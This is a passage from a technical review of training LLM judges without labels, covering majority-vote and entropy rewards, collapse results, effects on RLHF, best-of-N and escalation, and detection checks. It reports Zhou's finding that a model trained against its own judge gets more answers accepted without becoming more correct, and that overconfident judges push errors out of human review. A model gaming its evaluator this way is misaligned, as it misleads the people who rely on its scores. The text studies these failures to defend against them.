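where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the current model's, and β sets the price of moving. If the rewards stay fixed and training continues until it reaches the maximum, the solution is

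new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division by Z. Every other answer has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels Z, which shows that the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). For a judge with two verdicts, the logarithm of the odds is the margin, so a full step adds 1/β to the size of the margin whether or not the majority is right.

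Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict a probability of 55%, or odds of 1.22 to 1. With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The probability of the wrong verdict rises to 77% after one step, 90% after two and 96% after three.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each step increases its probability. The proof also assumes that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance a full step would cover, because otherwise the probability could rise in ever smaller steps and level off below 1. If every step were a full one, the total probability of all other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step, or about 0.37 with β = 1. For most of the confidence rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a similar proof.

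Real training updates the model by one small step, then takes a new vote. To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50, so its odds grew by about 18% per step. At that rate, the wrong verdict would go from 55% to over 90% in about 12 steps. Ordinary training would take longer because a model trains on each question only once per pass through the data.

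The KL penalty does little to slow this at the weights (β) developers use. Most of He and colleagues' runs had no KL term, and the rest used β = 0.005. At that value, a full step would multiply the odds by e^200, making the outcome practically certain. For majority voting, adding the KL term delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Sharpening can also raise a test score without changing which answer the model prefers. Suppose a judge's preferred verdict is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and it always gives that verdict a probability of 55%. If a developer samples one verdict per pair, about 52 will be right. After three full steps with β = 1, about 68 will be right, although the judge still prefers the wrong verdict on the same 30 pairs. The TTRL scores in the table are averages over sampled answers, so some of the improvement probably comes from this effect.

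### Accuracy rises, then the rewards stop working

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and sometimes better. As training continued, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, much as it did in image classifiers adapted at test time.

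They then compared five rewards, after tuning the settings for each one separately. All five sharpened the model, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Majority agreement | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far each next-token prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Low average entropy per token | Repetition |
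| High average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The responses are short because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards padding. If 50 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 1, adding 450 repeated tokens with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.1.

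Many judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A reward based on the probability of the whole text could teach them to give shorter reasons or repeat themselves, which would make their verdicts less accurate and harder to check. Judges that output only a single letter don't have this problem.

No setting prevented the decline. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the KL term, the number of sampled answers and the number of updates made from each set of votes. When they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. It collapsed sooner with more sampled answers per question, within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16. With 8 or fewer, it lasted the whole pass. In the most extreme test, the model made 1,024 updates from one fixed set of votes. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all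 three competition sets fell to zero.

Results depended heavily on the starting model. With majority rewards, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not necessarily safer.

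### One problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, rewarding a high average log-probability. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Training corrected this answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, training raised the probability of the answer the model already favored.

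The effect on other problems was more encouraging. He et al. picked six problems on which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and trained a model on each. The answers to two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right, even as the model became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problem. But these were the same two problems that training on them directly had fixed, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

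Training on few problems was also safer. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more began earning high rewards for wrong answers. When He and colleagues repeated the runs with different random samples, the models trained on 32 problems never collapsed and those trained on 512 always did. The small runs moved the model less than half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. He and colleagues suspect that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others.

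They tested this with 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the votes were wrong on every training problem and nearly unanimous. Accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems still rose, so "safer" means that the damage did not spread to other problems. A developer who trained a judge on the 32 pairs that most needed a verdict could get confident errors on all 32, even if the judge still worked well on other pairs.

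### The dispute over wrong votes

Two other studies from 2026 give reasons to distrust majority rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only the Qwen models with extra training on mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewards for self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. These tests were easier than a real unlabeled task, because the researchers had used correct answers to remove problems that the model always or never solved.

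Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models learned almost as well as with clean labels. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong labels almost as easily as the right ones, and its reasoning often did not support even its correct answers.

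Training before reinforcement learning could fix this weakness. Majority rewards started to help when Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama model on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems, but not when they trained it on the final solutions to the same problems. The judge's starting ability may therefore matter more than the choice of unlabeled reward.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) traced most wrong rewards to answers that a model gave with medium frequency, which could be right or wrong. Answers it gave very often were mostly right, and rare ones were mostly wrong.

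They also found that GRPO makes the problem worse. It subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 90% of answers match the label, each of those answers gets a weight of 0.33, but if only 10% match, each gets a weight of 3. This emphasizes rare successes when the labels are correct, but when the labels come from a vote, it gives the most weight to the answers with the least agreement behind them. Dropping the division raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 75.0% and on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.6%, though the AIME gain is only about one and a half of its 30 problems.

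Yu and colleagues' full method adds a filter for medium-frequency answers and a final stage of ordinary training on answers that win a new vote. It raised the same model's average from 45.9% to 52.9%, but nearly six of those seven points came from the final stage, so further training on majority answers helped this model much more than cleaning up the rewards.

With two possible verdicts, the majority has at least half the votes, so its weight never exceeds 1. The large weights fall on the minority instead. If 95% of a judge's sampled verdicts agree, each dissenting verdict is penalized with a weight of −4.4, even if it is correct.

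*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) defends majority rewards on the grounds that each training step adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore barely affects its own question, and it does harm only if the errors from many questions push the model in the same direction.

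They measure this harm with the ratio R, the size of the sideways error divided by the size of the correct update. If errors and correct contributions have the same typical size,

R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_c).

Here B is the number of questions, ε is the share with a wrong majority, ρₑ measures how closely the errors align with one another, and ρ_c measures the same for the correct contributions. A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but not errors that share a direction. For example, suppose 30% of majorities are wrong and ρ_c is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), increasing the batch from 256 to 2,560 questions lowers R from 22% to 8%. If they share a direction (ρₑ = 0.04), the same increase lowers R only from 45% to 43%.

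In mathematics, the errors were almost unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, ρₑ was at most 0.0004 at the start, about what a random reward would produce, while ρ_c was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. The majority was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Across five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement error. This helps explain how TTRL could beat the votes it started from, since a model can learn from one problem how to solve another.

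Wilson and colleagues then deliberately flipped some of the correct rewards. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share by a single rule, reversing the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. A learned reward model also gave worse updates than majority voting, because it favored the same kind of response on every question.

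The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Rahman and colleagues also found that models tolerate 30% wrong labels. Wilson and colleagues call their result local, meaning it concerns the next update and not a whole training run, and true labels still gave better results by the end. They measured the alignment of errors at the start and after 10 and 20 steps, but most of the collapses He and colleagues saw came later. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly.

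At the start of training, majority votes and true labels gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct almost the same average update. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless found that training the same model on majority votes brought no lasting improvement, so a good first update evidently doesn't guarantee a good final result.

### Shared errors in a judge

The argument that errors cancel is much weaker for judges, because their known biases recur from pair to pair. When only two verdicts are possible, a wrong majority reverses a pair's whole contribution. Suppose a judge trains on 100 pairs, and the better answer is longer in 80 of them. A correct vote raises the weight on quality by 1 unit. It also raises the weight on length by 1 unit if the better answer is longer, and lowers it by 1 unit if shorter. The table compares three sets of votes.

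| Votes | Change in quality weight | Change in length weight |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | +100 | +60 |
| 20 wrong, spread at random | +60 | +36 |
| 20 wrong, wherever the better answer is shorter | +60 | +100 |

If 20% of the votes are wrong at random, the update is smaller but keeps the same balance between quality and length. A judge that always votes for the longer answer is also wrong 20% of the time, but it learns more about length than about quality. The accuracy of the votes would not distinguish these two cases.

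### What more votes can fix

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two causes of wrong majority votes. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, which the paper calls population-majority bias, or the sampled majority may happen to differ from that answer, which it calls sampling noise. The analysis covers questions with two possible answers, so it applies to a choice between two responses.

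Let V be the probability that sampling noise changes the result of the vote. If the most probable answer is right, the vote is wrong with probability V. If the most probable answer is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 1 − V, because only a lucky sample can save it. With m votes, and a probability ρ of a correct answer each time,

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

so V shrinks quickly as the number of votes grows. The next table applies this to a judge that is always 55% confident and whose preferred verdict is right on 70% of pairs. It shows how often the majority vote is wrong.

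| Votes per pair | Preferred verdict right | Preferred verdict wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 45% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 36% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 30% |

More votes lower the overall share of wrong labels, but not below 30%, because the judge prefers the wrong verdict on 30% of pairs. On those pairs, extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. This may partly explain why models in He and colleagues' experiments collapsed sooner when more answers were sampled.

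Wang and colleagues note that a strong but wrong majority looks just like a strong correct one, so a developer generally can't identify this bias without outside information. Their training method deals only with sampling noise, by making more cautious updates when the votes are divided. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons of models and tests.

Voting is useful for a judge that writes out its reasons, since different reasons can lead to different verdicts. A standard reward model gives the same two answers the same scores every time, so it has no sampling noise, and more votes cannot correct any of its wrong verdicts.

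## Effects of an overconfident judge on training, selection and escalation

An overconfident judge does more harm in some uses than in others. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the judge's margins, so inflated margins change the language model being trained. Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, so inflated margins have no effect if the top answer stays the same. Escalation sends uncertain cases to a person or a stronger judge, so false confidence keeps some cases from being reviewed.

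### Wider margins weaken the KL penalty

Training with a reward model usually has the same objective as in the previous section, the expected reward minus β times a KL penalty. Here the penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, a copy saved before training. For two answers A and B, the optimum is

odds of A over B = reference odds × exp(m/β),

where m is the judge's margin for A over B. The margin appears only in the ratio m/β, so tripling every margin has the same effect as dividing β by three. The developer ends up training under a much weaker penalty than the one they chose.

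The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer the judge favors, with β = 0.5 and only two possible answers.

| Reference probability of the favored answer | Margin 0.1 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 98% |

Suppose the judge rates the worse answer higher. In the second row, the reference model gives the better answer nine times as often as the worse one. With a margin of 1, the trained model still gives the better answer slightly more than half the time, but with a margin of 3 it almost never does. The penalty is meant to preserve what the language model has already learned, but the inflated margin overrides it.

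A wide margin can do harm even when two answers are equally good. If sharpening widens the margin between them from 0.1, a near-tie, to 3, the language model nearly stops producing one of them.

Real training runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, so the percentages show what training moves toward. A developer who knew that every margin had tripled could cancel the change exactly by tripling β, but no single value of β can cancel a change that widens some margins more than others.

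Many training algorithms remove the overall scale of the judge's scores. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of answers, which cancels any uniform rescaling. If a group has only two answers, the size of the gap between their scores cancels too, so a near-tie affects the language model as much as a clear difference. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps still affect training.

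### When decisive rewards help

The case for decisive rewards rests mainly on Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows training. In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They measured real progress with a separate, high-quality reward model that served as a proxy for the true reward. The table shows four of the rewards they compared, all normalized to the same scale.

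| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward with compressed gaps ranked every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Across the rewards tested, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. Both correlations come from only a handful of rewards.

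High variance did not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because its rankings were inaccurate. In the main experiment, long training with an imperfect reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

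The theorem's lower bound on training time applies to an increase in any reward function, including the negative of the true reward. A judge with low variance therefore can't quickly make a language model worse, either. Widening the judge's margins removes this limit on harm as well as the limit on improvement.

Razin and colleagues advise against multiplying the scores to increase their variance. When variance is low, random noise can dominate the training signal, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the pattern of results. They suggest encouraging larger margins while training the reward model. This training normally uses labeled pairs, so the labels determine which response in each pair is trained to score higher.

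The argument therefore supports wider margins when the judge already ranks the language model's own answers well but scores them too close together. Accuracy on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the judge ranks those answers well. The reward model trained on existing answers was 76.2% accurate on answers from that dataset, but only 58.7% accurate on the language model's own. The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the language model, so a judge that clearly separates one model's answers may barely separate another's.

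Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, deliberately widen the gaps between scores. For each group of answers, their method spreads the scores as far as possible while keeping the same average, staying within the allowed range and never reversing the order. The top answers get the maximum score and the bottom ones the minimum, with at most one score in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely answers with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 would receive 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the variance tenfold. Yang and colleagues report that training with their method is significantly more efficient than with ordinary GRPO.

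Normalization would not cancel this adjustment, because the adjustment changes the relative sizes of the gaps. The gap between the two middle answers grows from 0.2 to 1, while the gap between the top two disappears. If the judge had the middle two in the wrong order, the language model would learn that mistake as strongly as the judge's clearest verdict. The method takes the judge's ranking as given, so its benefit depends on that ranking being right.

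### Training against a judge's mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a language model trains against a judge that accepts many wrong answers. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It wrote four answers to each training problem. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used DPO to make the accepted ones more probable. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

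To check whether the answers were really improving, Zhou used a "hidden anchor", which automatically compared each final answer with a known solution. Neither the judge nor the model being trained had access to the results, and training did not use them. The table shows the outcome on 1,319 test problems after two rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
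| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

In one run, the judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%, while it continued to accept 96% of correct ones. Such a rise can happen even if the judge stays the same. On a smaller set of problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from afterward. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

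The danger is greatest when the language model is often wrong, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was only about 9 points. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the acceptance rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

This experiment shows how training can exploit a judge's wrong verdicts, but not that sharpening caused them, because nobody had trained the judge to be more decisive. Zhou converted every score to "accept" or "reject" at a cutoff of 0.5, so a score of 0.51 had the same effect as one of 0.99. A sharpened judge with the same verdicts would therefore have produced the same training pairs. Sharpening would have made the result worse only if it led the judge to accept more wrong answers.

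### Selecting the best of several answers

Extra confidence alone does not affect best-of-N sampling, which picks the same answer after any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as tripling them all. Razin and colleagues note that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this use, however small the gaps between its scores.

There is an exception when a developer adds up scores from several judges. Suppose one judge prefers answer A by 1 point and two others prefer B by 0.6 points each. B wins by 0.2 points. If the first judge becomes overconfident and its margins triple, A wins by 1.8 points, even though none of the judges has changed its verdict.

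Otherwise, sharpening affects selection only if it changes the ranking. The earlier example of a judge that weights quality and length illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose quality and length vary independently among 16 answers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores averages about 1.77, and the chosen answer's expected quality and length are each 1.77 times the judge's weight on that trait.

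| Weight on length | Average quality of the chosen answer | Average length of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.88 |

Both columns are in standard deviations above the mean. Raising the length weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the gain in quality by only about 9%, but puts the chosen answers much further above the mean in length. The loss of quality would be larger if longer answers tended to be worse.

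The number of candidates, rather than the size of the judge's margins, determines how strongly selection favors the judge's errors. Zhou tested this by having a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. With one candidate, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the hidden tests. Choosing from 16 candidates raised the gap to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. More candidates gave the judge more chances to find a wrong program that it would accept.

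### Escalating uncertain cases

Escalation relies on the judge's confidence more directly than training or selection does. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested a system built around JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. JEV compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the system averages the probabilities. If the preferred answer's average is at least 90%, the system accepts JEV's verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its decision replaces JEV's.

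Li and colleagues chose the 90% cutoff on 96 labeled pairs, accepting as many of JEV's verdicts as possible while keeping accuracy on those pairs within two points of GPT-6's. They fixed this rule before looking at any results on the 1,610 test pairs. The system escalated 31.5% of the test pairs, which included 85% of JEV's errors. It was 93.4% accurate, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair.

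Now suppose that unlabeled training triples all of JEV's margins and the developer leaves the cutoff at 90%. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a margin of 2.2, so the judge now meets the cutoff whenever its original margin was at least 0.73. It therefore decides without review every case on which it was originally at least 67.5% confident.

Li and colleagues report results at other cutoffs, which give an estimate of the damage from sharpening JEV, although they did not sharpen it themselves. They tested the system on 570 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, from two harder benchmarks, PPE and a part of JudgeBench. In the table, the 70% cutoff stands in for the tripled judge. Because 70% is slightly stricter than 67.5%, it probably understates the damage.

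| Benchmark | Cutoff | Pairs escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 90% | 58% | 60% | −0.3 points |
| PPE | 70% | 28% | 29% | −4.5 points |
| JudgeBench | 90% | 63% | 66% | −1.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 70% | 32% | 34% | −10.0 points |

The number of reviews and the cost both fall by about half, so a developer who tracked only those figures would see an improvement and miss the additional errors, which are all in cases that nobody reviews.

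If every margin had exactly tripled, raising the cutoff from 90% to 99.86% would restore the original decisions. Finding that value would normally require new labeled pairs. A judge that reports whole percentages would also show both 99.86% and 99.99% as 100%. If the judge has become as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts, no cutoff can separate the two.

JEV is already overconfident on some material. When Li and colleagues paired a better answer with a worse one in a more elaborate style, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer had the more elaborate style. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV's average confidence was 91%, but it agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels. Its confidence on these responses did not help identify which verdicts were wrong. If sharpening strengthened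 a preference for elaborate style, JEV would make confident errors on more pairs.

### Errors a second judge can correct

Escalating an error helps only if the second judge gets the case right, and this is much more likely when the first judge was unsure. In Li and colleagues' main data, JEV got 96 items wrong with less than 60% confidence, and GPT-6 got 63 of them right. On the 2,332 items where JEV reported 100% confidence, both judges were right or both were wrong in all but two cases.

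*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern in a comparison of JEV with three inexpensive language-model judges on individual grading criteria. Those judges repeated 96.0% of JEV's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Escalating from JEV to one of them beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the cutoffs were chosen using the correct labels.

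Sending a judge's most confident verdicts to another language model would therefore correct few errors. The greater loss comes when sharpening turns an uncertain wrong verdict into a confident one, because a second judge could often have corrected it.

Zhou's results suggest that the second judge's procedure matters as much as its ability. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by training when told to recompute the solution while checking an answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Writing an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. A smaller judge did slightly worse on the programming problems when it had to commit to its own solutions, because most of them were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, which most essays and advice do not have.

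## Detecting and limiting harmful sharpening

A judge's confidence can't show whether sharpening has worked, because the training is designed to raise confidence. A useful check must measure something the training did not optimize. The most dependable checks add information from outside the judge, such as a few trusted labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* compared ten ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy from its predictions. It ran Tent on two different networks side by side, at learning rates that either kept both stable or were high enough to make both collapse. The table gives the rank correlations between three of the estimates and each network's accuracy.

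| Estimate | ViT-B/16, stable | ViT-B/16, collapsing | ResNet-50, stable | ResNet-50, collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.94 | −0.52 |
| Variety of predicted classes | −0.68 | 0.72 | −0.92 | 0.71 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Average confidence closely tracked accuracy in the stable runs but moved in the opposite direction in the collapsing ones. Another estimate of accuracy, the share of predictions above a confidence threshold, failed in the same way, even though the threshold was set using 10,000 labeled photographs. Adaptation changes how confidence relates to accuracy, so a threshold fitted beforehand stops working.

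The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. It is high only when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. If the norm is scaled to a maximum of 1, a judge with two verdicts scores 0.5 when it is undecided on every pair and 0.71 when it always picks the first answer with certainty. A judge that always picks the longer answer with certainty scores close to 1 if the answers appear in random order. The nuclear norm could therefore detect a collapse into one position, but not a preference for length.

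The same paper uses the nuclear norm to set each network's weight in a combined prediction. With ViT-B/16 and a second network that often collapsed, this raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.8% when each network minimized its own entropy, and from 38.6% to 44.1% when both minimized the entropy of the combined prediction. The weighting reduces a failing network's influence but does not repair it, and it could not help on foggy images, where both networks collapsed.

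Combining ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 reached 46.1% without any entropy minimization, while the two networks reached 42.9% and 43.9% when adapted separately. A developer might therefore try adding a second judge before sharpening the first. However, the weights for combining the networks came from labeled images. A second judge with the same bias would also add little, as with the ensembles of probes described earlier.

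Press and colleagues' Weighted Flips method estimates a classifier's accuracy from how many of its predictions change during adaptation. They record the classifier's predictions on 1,000 images, adapt it for 1,000 steps, and count the changed predictions, giving more weight to initially confident ones. If the images already form tight clusters, few predictions should change. A fitted curve converts the weighted count into an estimate of the original classifier's accuracy. A count of 0 corresponds to 76% accuracy, and a count of 100 to 47%. Across 23 datasets, the average error was 5.75 percentage points, about 30% lower than that of the next best method.

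This curve would not apply to a judge. Press and colleagues fitted it to labeled images, so a developer would need to refit it on many labeled sets of answer pairs on which the judge's accuracy varied. The method also estimates accuracy before adaptation, but the developer wants to know what the training changed. Worse, a consistent bias produces few flips. The judge that went from 60% to 99% confidence without changing a verdict would have zero flips, although it was wrong on 30% of its pairs.

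### Anchor labels and conflict pairs

Labeling pairs whose verdicts changed during training gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy than labeling the same number of pairs at random. If a judge chooses between two verdicts, its accuracy can change only on the pairs where its verdict changed. Suppose training flips 600 verdicts out of 10,000, and people label 200 randomly chosen flipped pairs. If 90 of those flips were corrections and 110 were new errors, the estimated drop in accuracy across all 10,000 pairs is about 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. A random sample of 200 from all 10,000 pairs would include only about 12 flipped ones, and the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

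This shows the change in accuracy but not how accurate the judge is or whether its confidence is justified. To measure those, a developer needs anchor labels, a small set of trusted labels kept out of training. The developer runs the old and new judges on the same anchor pairs and compares their accuracy, loss and number of confident errors. Loss and confident errors can increase even if no verdict changes.

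An average over random pairs can still hide a growing bias, as in the earlier example of a judge that learned to pick the longer answer every time. A developer who suspects a length bias should therefore sample many pairs in which length and quality conflict. With 200 such pairs and 35% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 42%, well below chance. If the shorter answer is better in 20% of pairs, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 conflict pairs. The standard error would then be 7.5 points, and the interval would reach almost to 50%.

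Finding conflict pairs takes work because a developer must know which answer in each pair is better. In mathematics, an answer key makes it easy to pair a short correct solution with a long wrong one. For essays, people might have to label 1,000 pairs to find 200 conflicts. The other 800 are still useful, because a judge that had switched to preferring short answers would do very well on the conflict pairs and badly on the rest.

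The pairs should also be made of answers from the language model that the judge will score, because Razin and colleagues found that a reward model can be much less accurate on such answers than on an existing dataset.

Anchor labels become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer compares 20 equally good judges on the 200 conflict pairs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 6 points too high through luck alone, assuming the judges' errors are independent. Testing the chosen judge on a second set of labels, used only once, avoids this problem.

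### Swapping the order and changing only the length

Some tests need no labels because the developer knows how a change to the input should affect the verdict. Reversing the order of two answers should not change which one wins. Comparing an answer with an exact copy of itself should give a margin of zero, so any other margin directly measures position bias. A standard reward model passes both tests automatically.

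A developer can test a judge for length bias by adding sentences to one answer that repeat what it already says. A reader might reasonably rank the padded answer lower, so a higher score from the judge is a warning sign. The rewriting test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, described earlier, applies the same idea to jargon, vagueness and other features, with human judgments for comparison.

Sharpening enlarges every margin, which complicates comparing a judge's length preference before and after training. Dividing the effect of padding by the typical margin separates a stronger length preference from a change of scale. Suppose padding raises an answer's score by 0.2 before training and 0.8 afterward, while the typical margin grows from 1 to 4. The effect of padding is still 20% of the typical margin, so the judge relies on length no more than before. If padding instead added 2 points after training,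 its effect would have risen to 50% of the typical margin, and the judge would be relying more on length.

A judge can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because each test shows only that the judge ignores a particular change. The tests are useful alongside anchor labels but can't replace them.

### Assumptions about what good predictions look like

Entropy filters, resets and rewards for keeping some entropy all limit how far training goes, but they provide no evidence about which verdicts are right. Other remedies add information, such as assumptions about the data.

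The diversity term that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020 assumes that predictions should cover the classes fairly evenly. Their full loss is

loss on labeled examples + λ × (average entropy of each prediction) − β × (entropy of the average prediction).

If a judge is certain that the first answer is better in each of four pairs, both entropies are zero. If it is certain that the first answer is better in two pairs and the second is better in the other two, the average prediction is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit, which lowers the loss.

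In a test that moved from computer-generated images to real photographs, this method reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the best of four other methods. Wu and colleagues chose λ and β by using the labeled computer-generated images to estimate the error on photographs. The diversity term favors predictions spread evenly across classes, whether or not they are correct. Like the corrections for dominant classes described earlier, it could counteract a position bias but not a length bias.

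*SENTRY* (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2020) randomly alters each image several times in ways that should preserve its label. If most of the altered copies get the same prediction as the original, training lowers the entropy of the classifier's prediction on that image, making it more confident. Otherwise, training raises the entropy, making it less confident. The method beat earlier ones on 27 of 31 tests of adapting a classifier from one kind of image to another.

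For a judge, the altered copies could include the same pair in reverse order. Training would then push the judge towards a tie whenever its verdict depended on position, instead of making every verdict firmer. Reversing the order doesn't change the lengths, so training would still strengthen a length preference unless other alterations changed them. SENTRY raised average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on the worst group, probably for the same reason. Alterations that leave the background in place can't reveal that a prediction depends on it.

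### Buying labels for the most harmful errors

Labels provide more direct information, but adding a small number at random may not be enough. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with majority votes as pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, as in earlier studies. Training stayed stable when they used the correct answers to remove every question whose majority vote was wrong. Wrong votes therefore seem to have caused the collapse over a whole run, whatever happens in a single update.

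The CARE method uses two small classifiers to divide the questions. The first predicts whether the vote on each question is right. CARE trains on the votes rated most likely to be right, giving less weight to the less reliable ones. For the other questions, the second classifier estimates how much a correct label would change the training signal. CARE obtains labels for those with the largest expected change and drops the rest.

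The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems when the developer can afford labels for 20% of the questions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
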